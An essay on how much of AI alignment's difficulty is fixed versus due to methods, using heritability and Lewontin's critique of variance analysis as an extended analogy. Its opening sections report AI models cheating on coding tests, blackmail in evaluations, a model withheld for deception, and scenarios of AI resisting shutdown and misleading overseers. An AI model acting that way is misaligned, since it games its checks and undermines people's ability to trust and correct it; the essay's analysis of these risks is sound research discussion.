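# How Much of AI Alignment's Difficulty Is Fixed? The Share Question and the Lesson of Heritability

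## What is being asked when people ask how hard alignment is

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is very capable. It is a problem because developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can score well without doing what they want. For example, a model that earns reward whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to cheat on the tests instead of writing working code. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model had a marked tendency to cheat.

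People can correct cheating they can see, so the worry is about systems whose work they can no longer check. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic divides this worry into two problems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Outer alignment is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, who have no ground truth to correct it against. Inner alignment is making sure that a model that behaves well under inspection does so for reasons that will carry over to situations nobody can inspect.

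In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the outcome to avoid as a loss of control. In this scenario, AI systems resist shutdown, mislead the people in charge of them and gather resources without permission, on such a scale that they end up with most of the power on the planet. How likely this is depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Even hurried developers will mostly manage alignment if routine engineering is enough, but a race to build the most capable system will probably end badly if it takes a decade of research that has barely begun.

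### The disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers think it is already fairly clear that alignment will not be very hard. Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, argued that existing tools will probably suffice, because current models are hard to turn dishonest by prompting alone. In one experiment he cites, the rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He takes this to mean that the model was following its users' apparent wishes all along. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

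Leike is also hopeful. After his team added some purpose-made training data, one class of misbehavior in tests, which had included blackmail, fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. But he describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

Others expect far worse. In *The Problem*, a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Superintelligence here means AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who signed the statement, said in a debate in August 2026 that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". In *Transcript*,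 the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) records that Yudkowsky's opponent, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, signalled high disagreement. That autumn OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The Information reported the reaction of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, under a headline based on his view, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

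Much of the disagreement is about what the good behaviour of present models can show. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two AI forecasters, got stuck on the same question in a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Hubinger thinks the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote out their misaligned reasoning openly. If so, falling rates of misconduct are good evidence about systems that people can check but weak evidence about systems they cannot. Leike is optimistic, but he would not dispute this.

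These estimates are also hard to compare because several of them depend on what people will do. MIRI's forecast assumes roughly today's methods, and Dalrymple's lower figure holds even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that would slow them down. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, makes the condition explicit, putting the risk at 7% if strong international cooperation buys about ten years for safety work and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These figures are one researcher's judgements, without experimental support, but the wide gap between them comes entirely from differences in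 what people might do.

### Problem profile and competence profile

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, names the two ingredients. The problem profile is "the settings of the underlying technical parameters relevant to the alignment problem". He writes that nature sets it and people do not control it. His examples include which ways of training lead by default to scheming (an AI system hiding its real aims from its trainers to gain power later) and which errors in a training signal lead to which kinds of misalignment.

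The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which our civilisation would avoid a loss of control, whether or not it also secured the main benefits of superintelligence. It is much more "up to us", though he adds that any given group of people has limited control over it. His three main factors are progress in making AI safe, skill in judging how dangerous a given development is, and the ability to hold back when necessary.

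His rule for combining the two is short. Take each possible problem profile, multiply the probability of facing it by the chance of avoiding failure under it, and add up the results:

P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure | profile)

With three profiles and invented numbers, the sum looks like this.

| Problem profile | Probability of facing it | Chance of avoiding failure under it | Product |
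|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Severe | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.73 |

The chance of failure is therefore 27%. The probabilities of facing each profile express ignorance, since only one profile is true and nobody knows which, so research can change them. Hubinger, for instance, once gave a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce catastrophic misalignment by itself. About two years later, after models had grown substantially larger, he lowered it to 1–5%. Better methods raise the chance of avoiding failure under a given profile without changing how probable that profile is. If more restraint raised that chance from 0.20 to 0.50 for the severe profile, the overall chance of avoiding failure would rise from 0.73 to 0.79.

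The 0.20 depends on both nature and people, since it is the result of one particular response to one particular problem profile. Carlsmith's definition of competence also combines the two, because he defines it by listing problem profiles. He sometimes simplifies by treating hardness and competence each as a single scale, but he notes that this leaves out how a strategy such as heavy investment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might work for one profile and do much less for another.

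### Three measures of difficulty

So far "hard" has meant "likely to fail". People also use the word for two other quantities.

One is the alignment tax, which Carlsmith describes as the additional time and other resources that safety requires. A proposed measure of it is a ratio of years. The numerator is the time humanity would need to build aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work) if it refused to build any AGI until it was more than 95% confident of safety. The denominator is the time it would take to build AGI in the world as it is. A ratio of 1 means safety adds no time, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the wait.

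The other is the least effort that would suffice. Chris Olah, a colleague of Hubinger's, drew a scale of effort that runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous open question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks it is still very possible that alignment is an Apollo-sized task. The effort needed may also depend on who makes it. The LessWrong user frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, suggests that it may be easier for AI systems to align their successors with themselves than for people to align AI with human values, because a wider range of futures may satisfy machine values.

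The three measures can rank the same two situations differently. Suppose that in both, developers who ignored safety could build AGI in ten years. In the first, the waiting problem, ten researchers can make the system safe in five years, but each experiment depends on the one before, so extra staff cannot shorten the work. In the second, the staffing problem, the safety work takes one year but needs 1,000 researchers. Suppose also that adequate work leaves a 4% chance of failure and inadequate work a 60% chance.

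| Measure | Waiting problem | Staffing problem | Which is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment tax | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 | 11 ÷ 10 = 1.1 | Waiting |
| Least sufficient effort, in researcher-years | 50 | 1,000 | Staffing |
| Chance of failure with 2,000 researchers and one year | 60% | 4% | Waiting |
| Chance of failure with 50 researchers and five years | 4% | 60% | Staffing |

The waiting problem is harder when measured by the tax, while the staffing problem is twenty times harder when measured by researcher-years. Either problem can be harder when measured by the chance of failure, depending on whether the developers are rich and hurried or few and patient, even though the problems themselves are the same in the last two rows. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a situation and still disagree about how hard it is because they have different measures or different developers in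 mind.

### The share question

The chance of failure is the measure that matters most for estimates of danger, and it can be written as a function. Let N stand for the fixed facts, meaning whatever no developer can change about the problem, such as how training errors spread in a learning system. Let M stand for methods, meaning everything people choose, including training techniques, amount of effort, caution and timing. Let Y be the outcome, counted in failures per 100 attempts. The attempts are imaginary repetitions, since with superintelligence there may be only one real try. Then

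Y = f(N, M)

where f gives the outcome for every pairing of facts with methods. In this notation, Carlsmith's sum takes M as whatever our civilisation would actually do and averages over the possible values of N.

The share question is what proportion of alignment's difficulty is due to fixed facts and what proportion is due to methods. An answer would be two percentages that add up to 100, such as 70% and 30%. Carlsmith does not ask for these percentages, and his rule does not need them. But once the causes are sorted into two groups, it is easy to go on to ask how much each group contributes. Researchers studying genes and environments took a similar step long ago with heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences.

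People who ask the share question usually want to settle something practical, often whether effort is worth making. Someone who hears that 90% of the difficulty is fixed may conclude that safety research could remove at most a tenth of the danger, and that the money should go elsewhere. A reader could draw the opposite conclusion from Greenblatt's figures. The risk falls from 75% to 7% as effort rises, so methods might seem to account for 68 of the 75 points, or about nine tenths. That subtraction is not part of Greenblatt's framework.

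People also ask because they want to assign blame. When OpenAI found in testing that its planned model was deceptive, an outsider would want to know whether the company had been careless or the task was beyond anyone's present skill. Knowing what share of the difficulty is fixed looks like a way to divide responsibility between the company and the problem.

A forecaster who thinks the difficulty is mostly fixed will expect similar results from every developer and generalise confidently from one to the rest, while one who attributes most of it to methods will first want to know who is building the system and how. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants an imagined US government project to make assessing the difficulty of alignment a central priority, so that its leaders can stop if they are not on track. She finds little scientific consensus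 on the difficulty, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could lie anywhere from very easy to impossible. The project's leaders would need to know whether their own methods will work in time. That question is about particular values of f, so they could answer it without knowing what share of the difficulty is fixed.

A small example is the easiest way to test whether the share question has an answer at all. Suppose the fixed facts are either mild or harsh, and developers use either an ordinary method or a careful one. The figures, which are invented, are failures per 100 attempts.

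| | Ordinary method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild facts** | 20 | 10 |
| **Harsh facts** | 90 | 20 |

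## What heritability measures and what it does not

That table is laid out like a farm trial, with two conditions nobody can change, two ways of working and a result in each cell. Biologists have long calculated shares of variation from such tables. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024), the term heritability dates from the 1930s, when breeders wanted to know how strongly traits such as milk yield would respond to selection.

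An organism's phenotype is any measurable trait, such as its height or its age at death. Its genotype is the set of genes it inherited. Environment usually means everything else that affects the trait, including food, infections and luck.

### Dividing up the variance

Suppose a gardener grows two varieties of a plant in two soils, with equal numbers of plants in each combination. The heights, in centimetres, are invented.

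| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| **Short variety** | 10 | 14 |
| **Tall variety** | 16 | 20 |

The mean height is 15. The four groups lie 5, 1, 1 and 5 centimetres from it, so the variance, which is the average of the squared distances, is (25 + 1 + 1 + 25) ÷ 4 = 13. The two varieties average 12 and 18, each 3 away from the mean, which gives a genetic variance of 9. The two soils average 13 and 17, each 2 away, which gives an environmental variance of 4. The parts add up to the whole:

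V_P = V_G + V_E

Here V_P is the variance of the phenotype. Heritability is V_G ÷ V_P, or 9 ÷ 13, about 69%.

The genetic and environmental variances add up to the total because rich soil adds 4 centimetres to either variety. If the tall variety reached 24 centimetres in rich soil instead of 20, the total variance would be 26, with a genetic part of 16 and an environmental part of 9. The remaining 1 is the interaction variance, V_G×E, which appears whenever the effect of the soil differs between varieties. The genetic variance would also rise from 9 to 16, although the gardener is sowing the same seeds.

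Covariance is the last term. Go back to the first table, but let the gardener put 80% of the tall plants in rich soil and 80% of the short ones in poor soil. The total variance rises to 20.2. The varieties and the soils still contribute 9 and 4, and the other 7.2 comes from the habit of pairing tall varieties with rich soil. The full formula is

V_P = V_G + V_E + V_G×E + 2 Cov(G, E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* lists the same terms, but writes the covariance term without the factor of 2. It notes that elementary introductions often present the two-term version as adequate, though it rarely fits real traits. Many evolutionary biologists assume that the extra terms are small, an assumption that the geneticist Richard Lewontin disputed in 1974.

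Genetic variance has several parts. The variance is additive (V_A) if each copy of a gene adds a fixed amount to the trait. Dominance variance arises when one copy masks the other. In the encyclopedia's example, a plant with two copies of version a is 1 unit high and a plant with two copies of version A is 2 units high, but a plant with one of each is also 2 units high instead of 1.5. Interactions between genes at different places in the genome can contribute as well. Broad heritability includes all of the genetic variance (V_G ÷ V_P), while narrow heritability includes only the additive part (V_A ÷ V_P).

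Breeders use the narrow version because a parent passes on only one copy of each gene, so effects that depend on a particular combination do not reliably reach the offspring. If a breeder selects parents 10 centimetres taller than average and their offspring are 4 centimetres taller than average, the narrow heritability is 0.4. Broad heritability is of little use for predicting offspring in this way. The share question still resembles broad heritability, because it lumps everything fixed together.

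### The twin calculation

Researchers can't raise people in plots as they do plants, so they compare twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The standard model splits the variance in a trait into three shares that add up to 1: additive genetic differences (A), the environment that twins share by growing up together (C), and everything else that differs between them, including luck and measurement error (E).

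The encyclopedia works through an example for height, in which the correlation is 0.95 between identical twins and 0.55 between fraternal twins:

identical: A + C = 0.95

fraternal: A/2 + C = 0.55

Subtracting the second line from the first gives A/2 = 0.40, so A is 0.80. C is then 0.15, and E, which covers differences even between identical twins, is 0.05. In this population, 80% of the variance in height is associated with genetic differences, 15% with the shared environment and 5% with everything else.

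Among other things, the calculation assumes that identical twins do not experience more similar environments than fraternal twins do. If people treat identical twins more alike, and this adds 0.05 to their correlation, the formula overstates the genetic share by 0.10, because it doubles any error in the difference. The true share is then 2 × (0.90 − 0.55) = 0.70. The calculation also assumes that parents do not choose each other for the trait. When tall people marry tall people, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formula underestimates the genetic share.

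The formula also works only if genetic effects are additive. Fraternal twins share only a quarter of dominance variance, so when such variance exists, the formula gives A plus one and a half times that variance. Douglas Falconer, the geneticist the formula is named after, introduced it informally and then rejected it for leaving out such effects. Finally, the equations have no terms for interaction or covariance between genes and environment, so any that exists is counted in A, C or E.

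The genetic signal is real despite these doubts. *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability* (Turkheimer, 2026) discusses a new study of 500,000 pairs of siblings that does not depend on comparing identical and fraternal twins. The study found 10 of 14 traits heritable, including height and asthma but not birth weight or handedness.

### "Fixed by nature"

A heritability of 0.7 means that genetic differences account for 70% of the variability in a trait across a population. The US government's health information site MedlinePlus warns against reading it as the share of the trait that comes from genes in any one person. It is an easy mistake to go from "80% of the variance in height is genetic" to "80% of your height comes from your genes". Taylor (2026), in *There's now one factor that decides more of your lifespan than anything*, asks how much of our lifespan is "down to good genetics" and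 answers that it is over half. Specialists can also draw conclusions from heritability about how much a trait can be changed. In a commentary in *Science*, *Rethinking the heritability of aging*, Bakula and Scheibye-Knudsen (2026) write that if genetics largely fixes lifespan, there is limited scope for influencing the rate of ageing.

A trait can depend completely on genes while its heritability is close to zero. Having one head is about as fixed by nature as a trait can be, and it depends on genes that direct the growth of the embryo. But in a population where everyone has one head, the total variance and the genetic variance are both zero, so heritability is zero divided by zero. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight makes the same point in *So you think you can heritable?* with an island where everyone is exactly 165 centimetres tall. If a few people had a different number of heads purely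 through accidents of development, heritability would be defined, and it would be zero. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* notes that human genes build the five-fingered hand, yet much of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents with power tools and machines.

High heritability also doesn't mean that a trait can't be changed. MedlinePlus gives phenylketonuria (PKU) as an example of a highly heritable disease. People with PKU inherit two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. The treatment is a diet low in phenylalanine. Langeveld, Sirrs and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment goals for adults with early treated PKU should be determined by*, report that people with the disease no longer develop profound intellectual disability since hospitals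 began screening newborns and starting the diet early.

The diet does not remove all the harm. Langeveld and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which adults treated from infancy had IQs averaging 0.6 standard deviations, or about 9 points, below those of comparison groups. In one study of about 150 such adults, 53% scored normally on all seven cognitive tests, compared with an expected 69% in the general population. O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, found gaps of 5 to 13 points in children. Several of them work for a drug company with an interest in further treatment, but their range includes the independent estimate of 9 points. Each four-week delay in starting treatment lowers IQ by around 4 points.

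The diet lowers the heritability of IQ by reducing the variance that the faulty gene contributes. Suppose that the disease lowers IQ by 50 points if untreated, a figure chosen for illustration, and by 9 if treated. The gene's contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of that loss, so treating every affected child divides the contribution by about 31 without changing the gene.

Heritability still gives some information about what people can change. Dynomight interprets a high figure to mean that the environmental differences already common in a population have little effect on the trait. Reading aloud to a child, for example, will not change its eye colour. But the figure reflects only the conditions people already live in, which did not include a special diet for newborns until doctors invented it. Low heritability does not guarantee that people can control a trait either,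 because the remaining variance may be mostly luck.

### Did the heritability of lifespan double?

A January 2026 study of lifespan shows how much a heritability figure can change while the genes stay the same. Twin studies had typically put the heritability of human lifespan at 20–25%, and recent studies of large family trees had put it as low as 6%. *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50% when confounding factors are addressed* (Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 55%.

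They separated two kinds of death. Intrinsic deaths come from ageing and disease processes within the body, and extrinsic deaths from outside causes such as accidents, violence and infections. The simplest model of this type gives the risk of dying at age t as

m(t) = m_ex + a·e^(bt)

where m_ex is a constant yearly risk from outside causes and the second term is a risk from ageing that grows exponentially. Shenhar and colleagues used two more elaborate models with the same division. They fitted each one to historical death rates and then simulated twins. Identical twins received the same ageing parameter, fraternal twins received parameters with a correlation of 0.5, and the team adjusted the spread of the parameter until the simulated lifespans of identical twins correlated as strongly as the real ones. They then turned m_ex down to zero, left everything else alone and applied Falconer's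 formula to the new lifespans.

| Twins | Years of birth | Heritability from recorded lifespans | Heritability in the models without extrinsic deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish registry | 1870–1900 | 23% | 47–57% |
| Swedish registry | 1886–1925 | 35% | 56% |
| Swedish ageing study | 1900–1935 | 33% | 47–53% |

The ranges in the last column show the difference between the two models. A similar exercise with siblings of American centenarians gave 45–62%, and the weighted average was 55%.

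Extrinsic deaths lower estimated heritability because they make twins' lifespans less alike. If one identical twin drowns at 25 and the other dies of heart disease at 80, their genes did not cause the gap. In a simulation of three genetic groups, the correlation between identical twins was 0.37 without extrinsic deaths and 0.13 with an extrinsic death risk of 3 in 1,000 a year. In real data on Swedish twins born between 1900 and 1935, extrinsic mortality fell by a factor of three from the earliest births to the latest, and heritability estimated without any model correction roughly doubled.

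Many readers thought the study had corrected a mistake. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where the study originated, said extrinsic deaths had masked the earlier estimates. Glorioso, in *Your Genes Matter More Than You Were Told*, wrote that the paper had "finally set the record straight", and Bakula and Scheibye-Knudsen asked why previous estimates might be wrong. The study's title calls extrinsic deaths a confounding factor, which suggests a distortion that researchers should remove.

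Kaare Christensen, an epidemiologist at the Danish Twin Research Center, disagreed. He told Scientific American (*How long you live may depend much more on your genes than…*) that the 25% and 55% figures do not conflict because they measure different things, and that "in the real world, people die from both kinds of death". dynomight's *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined* argues that removing car accidents gives the heritability for a world without them rather than correcting a bias.

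Some invented numbers support them. Let genetic differences contribute 55 units of variance to lifespan, chance and habits that affect ageing 45, and extrinsic deaths 140. Heritability is 55 ÷ 240, or 23%. Without the extrinsic deaths it is 55 ÷ 100, or 55%. Neither calculation contains an error, and the genetic contribution is 55 units in both. (In the actual models the genetic variance changes as well, since early deaths squeeze the averages of the genetic groups together.)

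So 23% was a sound estimate for Danes born between 1870 and 1900, many of whom died of infections and accidents. Anyone who treated it as a measure of how much genes affect ageing in general was mistaken. Uri Alon, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that the higher figure, 55%, is more relevant to people born today, which is a claim about which environment the estimate should describe. Even for people born today, 55% may be too high, because outside risks have fallen but not vanished. Dynomight reads about 40% off the paper's own curves at roughly modern levels of risk.

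Heritability estimates can still be wrong once the environment is specified. *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability*, a preprint from April 2026, considers the possibility that families also differ in their inherited susceptibility to outside causes of death. Its simulations suggest that leaving this out raised the estimate by about 9 percentage points. The low figures from family trees also came partly from a correction. *Estimates of the Heritability of Human Longevity Are Substantially Inflated due to Assortative Mating* found that the lifespans of in-laws also correlate, which shared genes cannot explain. Both papers argue that earlier estimates were wrong for a given set of conditions, whereas most of the rise from 23% to 55% comes from changing the conditions.

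Shenhar and colleagues write that heritability is "not a fixed quantity like the gravitational constant". The demographer Tim Riffe, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Human life expectancy is more hereditary than previously thought* (2026), adds that the largest gains in longevity have historically come from better living conditions, education and public health. By cutting extrinsic deaths, such measures made people live longer and also made lifespan more heritable. The rise in heritability was therefore not a sign that these efforts were achieving less.

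### Carrying the idea over to alignment

The comparison below extends these biologists' reasoning to AI alignment, which they were not writing about. Dynomight comes close to this comparison by asking what percentage of the difference in fiction writing between language models is due to their code, rather than their data or hardware. Dynomight expects that an AI expert would respond with a funny look and prefer to ask what one particular change would do to one particular model.

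| Heritability | In the lifespan study | In the share question |
|---|---|---|
| Trait (phenotype) | Age at death | Failures per 100 attempts, or the cost of avoiding failure |
| Genotype | Inherited genes | Fixed facts, such as how training errors spread |
| Environment | Infections, accidents, medical care, habits | Methods: training techniques, effort, caution and timing |

If the comparison holds, a finding that 90% of alignment's difficulty is fixed would not mean that research could remove at most a tenth of the danger. The figure would describe only the methods already in use. A new method could remove much more of the danger, as the diet did with the harm from phenylketonuria, though such a method may not exist.

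The last row of the table is a loose fit because environment in biology includes luck, whereas people choose methods. Shenhar and colleagues attribute the unexplained half of the variation in lifespan partly to random processes in the body, and two training runs with the same recipe can also turn out differently. If an analyst worked out the fixed share and assigned the rest to methods, developers would get credit or blame for chance.

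The first row has another problem when the outcome is a single yes or no, such as whether people lose control of a superintelligent system. *Open problems in human trait genetics* explains that heritability does not naturally apply to yes-or-no traits. Geneticists get around this by assuming that a disease appears when a hidden continuous score passes some threshold, and they report the heritability of that score. Counting failures per 100 imaginary attempts is a similar workaround, and a share calculated from it would describe the imagined failure rate.

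Genes are also easier to identify than the fixed facts of alignment. A laboratory can read a genotype from a blood sample regardless of the person's diet. How errors spread in training may depend on the kind of model, which developers choose, so part of what looks like a fixed fact may belong under methods. Developers may also work harder when a problem looks severe, which would make their methods covary with the fixed facts. Finally, the twin calculation needs many people with different genes, but alignment has only one set of fixed facts.

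## Why interacting causes resist being divided

A heritability figure can be right for one population and still be no guide to what a new treatment would do, as the diet for phenylketonuria showed. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, traced the problem to the analysis of variance, the standard procedure for splitting variance into parts. The paper first appeared in 1974, during a dispute in which some writers had argued that because IQ is highly heritable, spending more on educating low scorers would achieve little. Lewontin answered that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. He thought people kept missing this because the analysis of variance looks like an analysis of causes.

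### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he says it is absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. He finds it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

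Defenders of heritability accept this point. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, reports general agreement that nobody can divide a 70-kilogram person's weight into 50 kilograms due to genes and 20 due to environment. Nor can anyone divide the 90 failures that harsh facts and an ordinary method produce in the two-by-two example into some due to the facts and some due to the method, because they all come from applying the method to the problem.

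Researchers therefore changed the question. Instead of asking how much of a person's height comes from genes, they asked how much of its deviation from the population's average goes with genetic differences. Lewontin writes the deviation as

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is the individual's score and μ is the population mean. G is the average score of everyone with the same genotype, E is the average score of everyone in the same environment, and e is random error. GE is the interaction, the systematic difference that the separate G and E terms don't explain.

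The same formula divides up the two-by-two example, with facts in place of genes and methods in place of environments. If mild and harsh facts are equally likely and half of all attempts use the careful method, the mean is 35 failures. Attempts under harsh facts average 55 failures, 20 above the mean, and so do attempts with the ordinary method. Attempts with both harsh facts and the ordinary method produce 90 failures, 55 above the mean. Of those 55 extra failures, the formula assigns 20 to the facts, 20 to the method and 15 to the interaction.

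Lewontin objects that this equation balances however the causes act, because the leftover terms absorb any remainder. Every term is also in units of the outcome, so a small environmental term may mean either that the environment hardly affects the trait or only that it hardly varies. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, think Lewontin expects too much, because heritability research looks for the causes of variation in a population and isn't meant to explain how genes build a trait.

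### One table, three sets of shares

Lewontin's next objection, which is harder to answer, is that G and E are averages over whoever is in the population, so they change when its make-up changes. He therefore calls the analysis local. The table below divides the variance of the two-by-two example for three populations of developers, with mild and harsh facts equally likely in each.

| | Half of attempts careful | 90% careful | 90% ordinary |
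|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures | 35 | 19 | 51 |
| Total variance | 1,025 | 289 | 1,249 |
| Facts | 400 (39%) | 64 (22%) | 1,024 (82%) |
| Methods | 400 (39%) | 144 (50%) | 144 (12%) |
| Interaction | 225 (22%) | 81 (28%) | 81 (6%) |

The 22% comes from the population in which 90% of attempts are careful. The average there is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 failures under mild facts and 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27 under harsh facts. Each average is 8 away from the mean of 19, so the variance due to the facts is 64, or 22% of the total variance of 289.

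The fixed facts and the result of each method under each set of facts are the same in all three columns. Only the developers' habits differ, yet the share of variance attributed to the facts ranges from 22% to 82%. The share reaches 82% because few developers use the careful method. That method still cuts failures under harsh facts from 90 to 20, so a high share for the facts does not mean that better methods would achieve little.

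Lewontin's general rule is that environmental variance depends on which genotypes are common, and genetic variance depends on which environments are common. He therefore calls the apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion".

### Response curves

Lewontin thought researchers should instead study the norm of reaction, or response curve, a list or graph of the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. In the two-by-two example, each row is a response curve with two points. As developers move from the ordinary method to the careful one, the curve falls from 20 to 10 under mild facts and from 90 to 20 under harsh facts.

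Response curves can also cross. Lu and Bourrat give an invented example of two plant genotypes at three temperatures, with equal numbers of plants in each group.

| Height | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| **Genotype 2** | 27 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| **Average** | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

The total variance is 49.7, of which genotype accounts for 25, temperature 0.7 and interaction 24. Moving from the first temperature to the third triples the height of one genotype and roughly halves that of the other, but these effects nearly cancel in the averages, so temperature accounts for only about 1% of the variance. Lewontin also warns that if most plants live at temperatures on one side of the crossing point, one genotype will look superior and the interaction small, even if neither is true over the whole range.

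He showed real curves from Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky, who had measured how well larvae of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. They compared strains that each carried two identical copies of one chromosome taken from a wild population. A few strains survived poorly at every temperature, probably because of a single harmful gene. Most strains did better at some temperatures than at others, and their curves crossed repeatedly, so the best strain at one temperature was often not the best at another.

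The fly results do not prove that human traits behave the same way. Peter Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, notes that fly researchers control both the genotypes and the conditions, which nobody can do with people. He adds that plotting everything against temperature makes the relevant environmental factor look easy to identify, which it usually isn't in studies of human behaviour. AI developers are somewhere between fly researchers and those who study people, since they can train the same model in several ways but cannot repeat the training under different fixed facts.

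### Removing a cause

When causes interact, the variance attributed to one cause need not equal the variance that would remain if the other were held constant. According to Lewontin, the psychologist Arthur Jensen treated the two as equal, taking the genetic variance to be what would remain if everyone had the same environment. In the two-by-two example, the facts' variance is 400 when half of attempts are careful. If every developer then adopts the careful method, the outcomes are 10 and 20, and the total variance falls from 1,025 to 25. If every developer instead adopts the ordinary method, the outcomes are 20 and 90, and the total variance rises to 1,225. Eliminating differences in method can increase the total variance because everyone may end up using the method whose outcomes depend more on the facts.

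The biologist Lancelot Hogben had raised a similar objection in the 1930s with Ronald Fisher, who introduced the analysis of variance. Lu and Bourrat illustrate it with their plants, whose heritability is 25 ÷ 49.7, or 50%. Turning every plant into genotype 1 would cut the variance by 66%, and turning every plant into genotype 2 would cut it by 34%. The 50% is the average of these two figures. In the two-by-two example, the methods' share of 39% is likewise the average of a 98% fall and a 20% rise.

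No one can carry out an average of two incompatible changes, and Lu and Bourrat doubt that the average is useful in causal reasoning. It is useful in forecasting, because the methods' share is also the proportion by which a forecaster's average squared error would fall if they learned which method each attempt used. But that reduction in error is different from the effect of changing the method.

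### Two meanings of interaction

Fisher eventually told Hogben that he saw the point, and that his own analysis "only considers additive effects". They had been using the word "interaction" for two different ideas, according to *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008). Fisher wanted to divide the variation in a population between nature and nurture, and he used the word for a statistical term in that division. Hogben, an experimental embryologist, meant the way genes and environment work together as an organism develops. Moore (2018), in *Gene×Environment interaction*, finds the same ambiguity in present-day psychology.

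The gardener's plants from the discussion of heritability illustrate the difference between the two ideas. No seed grows without soil, so the causes interact in Hogben's sense. But rich soil added the same height to either variety, so there was no interaction in Fisher's sense, and the variance could be divided between seed and soil. The comparison with bricks and mortar shows that nobody can divide a single outcome between causes that need each other, a conclusion the philosopher Elliott Sober also defends. That alone doesn't discredit variance shares. To show that they mislead about what an intervention would do, Lewontin also needs the effect of one cause to depend on the level of the other.

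Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, finds both ideas in ordinary questions such as why some people develop depression and others do not. An answer can describe the mechanism that produces depression in a person, or name the differences between people that go with differences in depression. "Why do some AI systems deceive their developers?" can be answered in the same two ways. An engineer trying to prevent deception needs to know the mechanism, while the share question is about the differences between systems.

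### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two causes interact statistically also depends on how one measures the outcome. Suppose developers record the hours they spend repairing a system after training, with these invented results.

| Hours of repair | Careful method | Ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild facts** | 10 | 20 |
| **Harsh facts** | 30 | 60 |

The ordinary method takes 10 more hours under mild facts and 30 more under harsh ones, so facts and methods interact when difficulty is measured in hours. But the ordinary method doubles the hours in both rows, and doubling always adds the same amount on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithms are about 1.00, 1.30, 1.48 and 1.78, so the ordinary method adds 0.30 in both rows and the interaction disappears. With equal numbers in each cell, the facts' share is 64% in hours and 72% in logarithms.

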